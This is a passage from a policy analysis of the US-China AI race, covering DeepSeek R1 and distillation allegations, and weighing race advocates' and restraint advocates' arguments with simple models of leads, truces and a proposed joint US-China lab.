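It is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained from knowing that o1 existed. o1 made a model like R1 look less risky to attempt. But training R1 cost only $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, and DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics. It could have afforded to try the same method on V3 without proof that it would work. Without o1, DeepSeek would probably have built something like R1, though perhaps later.

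### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Soon after R1's release, news reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately, according to Taipei Times (2026).

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of its paper. DeepSeek had told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. In the paper, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text written by AI. But some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

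That accidental learning can't have included o1's reasoning, because V3's training text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 and similar models, but these were far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, with GPT-4o scoring 9.3% on AIME 2024.

DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics and released in August 2024, before o1. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's chat version. The specialization in mathematics may explain why the method worked on such a small model. The experiment supports DeepSeek's claim that a model can learn to reason without seeing o1's outputs, although 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%.

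Outside researchers mostly believed DeepSeek. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called its denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure. But he thought other groups' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, though, so it could be true even if DeepSeek had used American models for other kinds of examples, such as writing or ordinary conversation. DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

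American officials and policy researchers continued to describe R1 as a product of distillation. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also called V3's reported training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

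The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3 and R1 but not for the originals. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. The other four are versions of GPT-4, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies may have evidence that they haven't published, but their list does not support the idea that R1 got its reasoning ability from o1.

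### Distillation after R1

The evidence of distillation is stronger for later Chinese models, but DeepSeek showed how well the technique can work. One of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples generated with R1. However, all six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on every test reported. Distillation can bring a model close to a stronger one with relatively little compute, but it doesn't by itself produce a better one.

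The most detailed figures on distillation come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had violated its terms of service to collect training material from Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |
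| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

DeepSeek, the company most associated with distillation, accounts for about 1% of the total exchanges. MiniMax collected 16 times as many exchanges as there were examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and Moonshot collected about four times as many. Not every exchange makes a useful training example, but these two companies probably collected enough to improve their models substantially.

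MiniMax also followed Anthropic's releases closely. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month. In a memo to the House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of leading American AI companies, the Taipei Times reported.

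Anthropic argued that rapid Chinese progress was not evidence that export controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its records. Even if its counts are right, they don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the government measured how important distillation was to Chinese AI as a whole.

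The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic, calling distillation the core of the strategy of six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5's public release, so it could have used this data only near the end of training. The data might have improved the finished model, but it can't explain how Moonshot built the base model.

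Distillation may also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios of the White House argued in an April 2026 memo that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. CAISI found larger gaps on tests that developers couldn't prepare for, which is consistent with his argument.

### The crackdown on distillation

US companies made distillation harder in 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards in October that limit how much of Claude's reasoning outsiders can extract. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if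 the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe Chinese developers' increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it turned to models from Google and Meta, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

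The crackdown is a rough test of premise 3. If Chinese developers didn't need American models, losing access wouldn't slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so they probably explain little of the delay before then.

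The delay was also fairly short. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until the chip rules meant it might slip into 2027. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that Z.ai says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Losing some access to American models seems to have slowed Z.ai but not stopped it. Moonshot seems more worried about chips, and expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

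### An independent rival and a pure follower

A simple model shows how much premise 3 matters to the restraint argument. It measures capability in months of US progress at full speed. China starts seven months behind, about its average lag since 2023. US developers then work at half speed for 12 months before returning to full speed.

An independent rival advances at full speed whatever the US does. After 12 months, US developers have made six months of progress and the rival has made 12. The rival started seven months behind, so it is now one month of progress behind. If the slowdown continued, it would catch up at month 14.

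A pure follower can only reproduce what US developers had seven months earlier. If US developers slow to half their usual pace, they make six months' worth of normal progress in 12 months. The follower then has what they had at month 5, which is 2.5 months' worth. It is still seven months behind in time, but the gap in capability has halved, from seven months of normal progress to 3.5.

The table also includes a half follower, which gets half its progress from its own work and half from copying what US developers did seven months earlier.

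| Month | Independent rival's gap | Half follower's gap | Pure follower's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (slowdown begins) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 (slowdown ends) | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The gaps are the same for the first seven months, whichever kind of rival China is. Even a pure follower keeps advancing at full speed until it has copied all the work that US developers finished before they slowed down.

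The difference becomes larger after the slowdown. An independent rival keeps everything it gained, so the US permanently loses six months of its seven-month lead. A pure follower's gain is temporary, and it is seven months behind again by month 19, because by then it has spent seven months reproducing work from the slowdown while US developers worked at full speed.

### Where DeepSeek falls between them

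DeepSeek followed American labs but did some of the work independently. It built R1 without having OpenAI's method or o1's reasoning to copy. Still, a fully independent rival should sometimes get somewhere first, and no Chinese model took first place on Epoch's index between R1 and Kimi K3.

Parrack estimates that extra compute might make a leading US company's research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese competitor's. On its own, the competitor would then advance at about 53% of the American speed. But Chinese developers have kept pace, staying around seven months behind on average. If following American work supplied the other 47%, China is close to the half follower in the table. This is a very rough calculation, because the estimate of 1.9 is uncertain and Chinese companies may use their chips better than it assumes.

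The share also changes over time, and a company that follows others' work may learn to do original work. Reproducing a model like R1 without instructions takes many of the same skills as inventing one. American researchers have already learned from DeepSeek. Sun said that almost all research in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1, and Tunstall said it had "kick-started a revolution." If US developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, which would give them more reason to try new approaches themselves.

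Leading would still be harder for Chinese labs than following. A leader has to run the experiments that fail, which takes chips that China lacks. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its own distillation experiment, saying that distillation is economical and effective but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In the half-speed slowdown, a follower that learned to lead might not gain much. If its own research ran at 53% of full American speed, only slightly faster than the slowed US developers, the gap would stay near 3.5 months. A complete US pause would be more dangerous for the American lead. Even a pure follower would catch up after seven months, though it would then have nothing left to copy and would have to stop. A company that had learned to lead could move ahead.

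## How race advocates used the episode

Race advocates mostly cited how close behind DeepSeek was, but they drew three different conclusions. Some concluded that the US should remove limits on its AI companies, some that it should build faster, and some that it should keep advanced chips from China. Only the first is directly an argument against restraint. These are separate policies, though people often argued for them together. For example, a government can restrict chip sales and still regulate its own developers.

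### Removing limits on American companies

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", Transformer reports.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers mainly to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. For most models, the requirement applied only if training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times what DeepSeek used to train V3, so an American company could have trained a model like V3 without reporting it. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the order was in force.

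At a February 2025 AI summit of governments and companies in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (Fox Business, *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CNBC there that DeepSeek confirmed a "very real competition" between democratic AI led by the US and autocratic AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. He asked people to imagine that only two countries could build electricity at scale (interview reprinted in Newsio, *'Game on'*).

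On 13 March Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for its planned AI strategy. He wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models", but that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing." He used competition with China to support requests on several subjects:

- **State laws.** Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted protection from them for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and gave SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed the previous September, as an example.
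- **Copyright.** If Chinese developers could train on any text and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over."
- **Infrastructure.** Money that the US failed to attract would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.
- **Chips.** The US should keep its export controls on China and could extend them to chips for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning.

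Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Altman had asked for AI regulation many times before OpenAI asked for protection from state bills. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence of a subsidy. DeepSeek's known funding came from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund.

House Republicans then tried to block state AI laws for ten years through a budget bill. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the responsible House committee, said "We have to beat China" in Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). In testimony to his committee, Thierer warned that European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules would squeeze American developers and undercut efforts to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told The Daily Signal that overregulation by "deep blue states" could leave the US "in a compromised position" against China,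 and added that some of the supporting analysis was classified.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Later that month the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a weaker version, which would keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome AI regulations" but accept "prudent laws". In March 2026 Johnson and other House leaders promised to act on a national AI framework so that the US could "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

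### Building faster

Trump spoke to House Republicans on 27 January 2025, the day a crash took about $1 trillion off US stocks, Nolan (2025) reported. He called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". He also thought it might be good news, because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less" for the same result, The Hill reported. In the same speech he promised to "unleash our tech companies", according to Townhall.

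Days earlier, Trump had announced a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure (Meyer 2025). Spending less is compatible with that plan only if companies put the savings into better models, as Amodei expected.

The day before the crash, Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the US created NASA and spent heavily on science. The comparison is inexact because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while R1 matched a model OpenAI had already shown. It also doesn't clearly support more spending. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* concluded that creative engineering would win, rather than "sheer financial heft and export controls."

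Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers and had a $249 million contract with the Defense Department. The day after both Trump's inauguration and R1's release, he ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Given the timing, he had almost certainly written the ad before he saw the model. He had held this position for years, and DeepSeek gave him new evidence for it.

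The case for building faster depends less on the five premises than the case against regulation does. More data centres would help the US whether China were one month behind or twelve. They also don't conflict with safety rules, unless the rules stop companies from building or using them.

### One power or two

Amodei used DeepSeek to argue for tighter chip controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He was certain American companies would have those chips, so he thought the future depended on whether China could get them too.

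If it could, the result would be a "bipolar world" in which both countries had AI that produced very rapid advances in science and technology. Amodei didn't expect such a balance to last. China might put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI, and it has a larger industrial base for building weapons. Even with equal AI, it could take the lead in everything else.

If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such AI, though Amodei was unsure how long this "unipolar world" would last. He thought a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can help build better AI. He said he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

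This is a much more developed argument for premise 5 than Andreessen's, because it explains how a lead of months could have lasting consequences. But it does not imply that the US should avoid regulation. If chip controls work, premise 2 fails and the US has room to be more cautious. Amodei did not ask the government to remove any domestic rule in his essay, and in 2026 he called for slowing frontier AI development.

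The argument's main weakness is that it compares the two worlds by who has the AI and leaves out whether the owners can control it. A unipolar world is safer only if the American companies' AI does what they intend and the US government uses it well. 404 Media objected that an American "AI dystopia" and a Chinese one were not "the only choices available to us."

Beall (2025) told the House committee on China that the US was in two AI races with China, the first of which was for commercial dominance. Amodei's argument is about more than market share, so evidence about who sells the most AI is a weak test of it.

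### From "DeepSeek is close" to "the US cannot afford caution"

The argument for removing limits usually appears with several steps missing. Written out in full, it looks like this:

| Step | Where it comes from | Support from DeepSeek's closeness |
|---|---|---|
| China is only months behind | Premise 1 | Strong |
| The proposed rule would cost US developers much of that lead | The claim that regulation slows innovation | None |
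| Chinese developers would keep their pace | Premises 2 and 3 | Mixed |
| Beijing would not accept similar limits | Premise 4 | Very weak |
| Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents | Premise 5 | None |

The second step depends on how much the rule slows American developers. If it slows them by a fraction *f*, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the old American speed, a lead of *L* months disappears after *L* / *f* months. The table shows the result for a seven-month lead, about the average since 2023, and for a six-week lead, the lowest estimate for Kimi K3.

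| Loss of US speed | Time to lose a seven-month lead | Time to lose a six-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 years | about 6 years |
| 10% | almost 6 years | 15 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 3 months |
| 100% (a complete stop) | 7 months | 6 weeks |

A race advocate has a strong case against a long moratorium, but a much weaker one against a rule that slows American AI development by 2%. The size of the lead matters, because a 10% slowdown that looks harmless with a seven-month lead could end a six-week lead in little more than a year. But the size of the slowdown matters at least as much, and the DeepSeek releases provide no information about it. Many of the state bills that Congress wanted to block concerned uses of AI, such as deepfakes or hiring software, and would have had little effect on how fast anyone trained a frontier model.

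China also narrowed the gap while the US had no general AI safety law and Biden's order required little more than reports from developers. So American regulation is unlikely to explain why the lead shrank, and removing it may do little to restore the lead.

Race advocates often undermined the third step themselves. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told CNBC in Paris that DeepSeek showed "the game is on", but he also said its model "was distilled from large models." If he was right about distillation, DeepSeek would have had less to learn from if there had been fewer new American models. R1's reasoning probably didn't come from OpenAI's models, so the evidence here supports race advocates better than Hoffman did.

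### When a small lead matters most

A better version of the argument is that although most rules cause little delay, nobody can be sure of the delay in advance. A government might expect a rule to delay developers by one month and find that it delays them by four, and laws are slow to repeal. That mistake would hardly matter with a two-year lead, but it could use up most of a seven-month lead that observers can measure only to within a month or two.

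Self-improving AI would make such a mistake more serious. Suppose a country's AI makes AI research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level, and the US reaches that level seven months before China. By the time China gets there, the US would be ahead by 70 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If American caution had earlier cut the lead to one month, the US would be ahead by only ten months' worth.

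This alone doesn't make the lead permanent, because China would still reach every level seven months after the US if its research sped up by the same factor. For the lead to last, China's research would have to speed up less, perhaps because it had fewer chips, or the US would have to use its temporary lead to hold China back. Amodei suggested only that a lasting lead was possible.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but if something like it happened, a government would regret having used up its lead on minor rules. That period would also be the most dangerous time to lose control of an AI system, because faults could grow more serious before anyone understood them. The US would then want to use its lead to slow down and check its systems. The argument therefore supports saving the lead for when caution is most valuable, rather than never using it.

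Some safety rules could also protect the lead. Requiring a company to guard its model weights against theft might delay it by a few weeks, but if someone stole the weights, the company would immediately lose the lead that model gave it.

### Commercial interests

Transformer argues that companies promote the idea of a race because they profit from it. It counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and says the company uses China to justify every proposal. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

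Transformer also reports on political spending. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's venture capital firm launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran ads warning about competition with China. The project's head has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead."

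A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some race advocates sincerely believe what they say, and Epoch's independent data support the claim that China is only months behind. Critics of the companies also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

The companies mostly agreed that China was close, but their recommendations followed their business interests. OpenAI, which trains on copyrighted text, wanted legal protection for doing so. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, and Anthropic wanted to deny chips to its Chinese competitors. This doesn't show that any of them was insincere, but it is a reason to check how each company got from DeepSeek's closeness to the policy it recommended.

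### The charge of inconsistency over chips

Some people who opposed safety rules because of China also wanted to sell China advanced chips. Sacks cited R1 to defend revoking Biden's order, but argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world."

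Critics see a contradiction in opposing a reporting rule to protect a lead of a few months while accepting the sale of AI training hardware to China. They argue that the sales should threaten that lead more, since it is hard to think of a disclosure law that could help Chinese developers as much as a large supply of H200s would.

Sacks answers that the US wins the race when "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, success depends on the spread of American chips, software and standards, so selling chips to China contributes to it. Sales could also slow China's progress toward independence by taking customers from Huawei. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports give this argument some support, since Chinese leaders evidently feared American chips would hold back their own industry.

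The reply makes Sacks's position on chips coherent, but it weakens his argument from R1. If the race is for market share, a Chinese model that comes within months of the frontier is much less alarming. A short delay would rarely be decisive either, because companies can win customers back. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction". Someone who agrees with him can consistently support chip sales, but has less reason to think that losing a few months would be a disaster (premise 5).

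The charge doesn't apply to every race advocate. Amodei wanted to ban exports of even the H20 chip to China, and OpenAI asked in its submission for both protection from state laws and strict chip controls.

### Johnson and Bessent in September 2026

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". He listed three questions facing Washington: how tightly to control access to frontier American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to spread American AI abroad. He did not list whether to slow down, which became a major question in September, when the heads of several leading American AI companies called for a slower pace.

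Johnson responded on CNN on 13 September that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", but that companies were free to slow down (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he repeated that the US would lose its edge under a moratorium, and said that AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

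The argument is strongest against rules like a moratorium, so Johnson's objection was reasonable on its own. But it doesn't fit with his position on voluntary slowdowns. If every leading American company chose to stop for six months, the US would lose as much ground to China as if Congress had ordered them to. Johnson may have trusted companies more than Congress to judge how much caution was right, or expected them to restart sooner. Those are arguments about who should decide, and they would apply even if China had no AI industry.

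John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, rejected the second step of the argument the same day. He thought Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead," as quoted in *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on premise 5. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this would rule out weighing the risk of China pulling ahead against the dangers of AI itself. Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%.

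Bessent responded to that warning by saying that the companies must take responsibility. "They can slow down any time they want to," he told CNBC, and he accused them of wanting a "liability shield" from the government, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He had some reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI's 2025 submission had cited competition with China when asking for liability protections. But if falling behind China were all that mattered, he should have been urging the companies not to slow down.

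Bessent also told Congress that Chinese companies distilled closed American models, and he wanted the US to develop more open-source ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The distillation claim weakens premise 3. More open-source releases would help American models spread, but they would also give Chinese developers finished models to study and build on.

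On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Bessent evidently thought some cooperation was possible. But an alert system wouldn't slow either country down, so even if China accepted, that would be weak evidence against premise 4.

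Chinese commentators had similar doubts about American intentions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that no American company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

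## How restraint advocates used the episode

Restraint advocates used the DeepSeek releases to make three arguments. Some said China was still behind, so the US could afford to be careful. Others said China had nearly caught up, so racing was a bad bet and a truce was more attractive. A third group said American racing was itself speeding up China's progress. The first two arguments conflict because they assume incompatible estimates of how far behind China was.

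### Spending the lead

Anyone who thinks China is well behind can reject premise 1 and treat the American lead as time for safety work. In early 2025 the best evidence for a large lead was OpenAI's o3. Goldstein and Salib pointed out that R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model and o3 was still far ahead. They also mentioned OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had distilled its model from GPT-4o, which would cast doubt on whether Chinese companies could build leading models from scratch. The point about o3 has held up better, because China took nine months from o3's release to pass it, while R1's reasoning probably didn't come from OpenAI's models.

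Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 relied on the US lead over China. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that the US would stay ahead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what happens if China doesn't slow down too, as Qi reported.

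The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said the US was leading China and played down calls for the government to slow AI. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. Trump and Amodei agreed that the US was ahead but differed over what it should use its lead for. That is mostly a question about premise 5, so evidence about China's lag couldn't settle it.

Even if the lag turned out to be only six weeks, this argument would still support precautions that slow development very slightly, since they would take years to use up that lead. The argument could also hold if Chinese developers depended heavily on American work, since they would then slow down too, after a delay. It could not justify a pause of several months. The blogger Scott Alexander and the research organization Forethought have estimated how much of the lead particular slowdowns would use up.

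### The footrace

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, supposed in their main argument that Chinese companies were now just as good as American ones. They thought the US should call off the race in that case because it was close, while race advocates thought the US should race harder.

Some restraint advocates imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the beginning, should probably run. Runners who start level should also run hard if winning and losing are the only options. But if they can agree to cancel the race, that is obviously better, because neither gets shot, even though neither gets the money.

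In the AI version, the prize is lasting military and economic dominance, and the loser is dominated or destroyed. When the two countries are level, both have a serious chance of losing. Racing is then worth less on average to the country that had been ahead, and its outcome is less certain, which matters if that country is risk-averse. A risk-averse person turns down an even chance of winning or losing $100,000 because losing it would hurt more than winning it would help.

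Under a truce, each country would give up its chance at dominance. Goldstein and Salib thought the countries could still get most of AI's benefits, including faster economic growth and cures for diseases, because none of these requires beating anyone.

### When racing pays

Goldstein and Salib made their case in words, but a short calculation shows how much depends on the stakes. Suppose winning is worth W to the US, losing costs it L, and a truce is worth 0. If the US has a chance p of winning, racing is worth on average

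pW − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, and so better than a truce, only when

p > L / (W + L)

If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the US should race only if its chance of winning is above two thirds. China can do the same calculation with its own chance of winning, 1 − p. The table assumes that both countries see the stakes the same way.

| How bad losing is, compared with how good winning is | Racing pays for the US if its chance of winning is above | Both countries prefer a truce if the US chance is |
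|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | never |
| Equally bad | 50% | never |
| Twice as bad | 67% | between 33% and 67% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% | between 9% and 91% |

Near parity is therefore not enough to make a truce attractive. If losing were only half as bad as winning is good, two countries with even chances would both want to race. The argument works only if losing is clearly worse than winning is good, which is why Goldstein and Salib put a bullet in their example. Some race advocates agree that losing would be that bad. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Someone who believes that should be very interested in a reliable truce.

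The table also shows how the argument could still hold if evidence showed that China was further behind. Suppose the American lead gives the US an 80% chance of winning. The US should race if losing is twice as bad as winning is good. If losing is ten times as bad, it should still prefer a truce. Nobody knows how to turn a measured lag of five to eight months into a chance of winning, because the chance depends on how long the race lasts and whether either country speeds up.

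Two complications pull in opposite directions. Racing might lead both countries to cut corners and lose control of their AI. If racing adds a chance q of such a disaster, and the disaster is as bad for the US as losing to China, the threshold rises to

L / ((1 − q)(W + L))

If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, racing is worthwhile only if the US has at least a 67% chance of winning. A q of 10% raises that threshold to 74%.

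The truce might also fail. If there is a chance c that China secretly keeps going and wins, the truce is worth −cL instead of 0, and racing pays when

p > (1 − c)L / (W + L)

If the countries are level and losing is again twice as bad as winning is good, the truce is better as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 25%. If losing is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 45%. A truce can therefore be worth having with imperfect verification, as long as the verification usually works.

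In Fortune, Babic and Wong (2026) disputed the idea of a race altogether. They compared AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Sharing the stag is better for both, so neither has reason to leave a partner they trust to stay. But each will settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave, so cooperation depends more on the players' confidence in each other than on policing.

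Cooperation is harder in Goldstein and Salib's race, because a country that could cheat safely would gain W. Babic and Wong's "stag" is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as escalation after one country overestimates the threat from the other. Their model seems right for that problem, since neither country gains from an accidental war, but it fits a contest for dominance much less well.

### Races with momentum

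Goldstein and Salib acknowledged that the size of a country's lead in AI may matter, unlike in a footrace, where winning by an inch earns the same prize as winning by a mile. AI that is 5% better might bring a country an extra 5% of the world's economic output, while AI that is 10% better might bring an extra 20%. They say such a race has "momentum", because each step ahead is worth more than the one before.

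Goldstein and Salib's figures fit a payoff that grows with the square of the lead. The first percentage point of advantage would then bring 0.2% of world output and the tenth would bring 3.8%, or 19 times as much. They accept that a country already well ahead should keep trying to extend its lead. But when two countries are level, each gains almost nothing from the next step, and the other can cancel that gain by matching its investment.

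The early steps matter more than this implies if a lead can grow by itself. If AI sped up AI research so much that a country's advantage doubled every year, a one-month lead would become an eight-month lead in three years. Getting slightly ahead of an equal rival could then be very valuable. Both countries would have more to fear from a race, but also more to gain by breaking a truce.

Momentum also makes Goldstein and Salib's conclusion depend more on the size of the US lead. By their reasoning, a country with a real lead in such a race should press on. The US led by five to eight months in mid-2026, and it is unclear whether that counts as "well ahead" or nearly level.

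### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib's proposed truce was a joint AI company with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and profits equally. Goldstein and Salib explained the choice a month later in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They argued that nuclear disarmament lets countries spend money on useful things instead of bombs, but that giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its medical and economic benefits.

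AI is easier to share than bombs, because a country can copy a finished model for almost nothing. If the leading country always shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and there would be no race. But the leader could keep its best model secret and share a worse one. The joint lab is meant to solve this problem. As long as it builds the world's best models, each country can be sure it has the best AI available.

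Goldstein and Salib suggested combining two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they called "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would direct their AI investments to it, giving it the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Its researchers would share ideas freely, which their employers would normally try to prevent. Brian Wong, one of the stag hunt's proposers, also used DeepSeek's success to argue for shared research, writing in *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China* that American and Chinese scientists would both gain.

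The most demanding part of the plan is sharing inference compute, the computing power used to run the models. A country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies of a model, so the two countries would have to split it roughly equally. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If inference compute is divided in the same proportion, the US would have to give China the use of four of every nine American chips. That would be a very large concession for a country that believes it is ahead, and the opposite of export controls.

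The plan would not necessarily slow AI down either. The lab would have to stay at the frontier, and two governments would fund it. The argument that the plan is safer depends on it removing the pressure to skimp on safety for fear of falling behind. This could help a good deal, but it would do less to satisfy someone who thinks even a careful monopoly would need to stop for a while.

### Does American racing speed China up?

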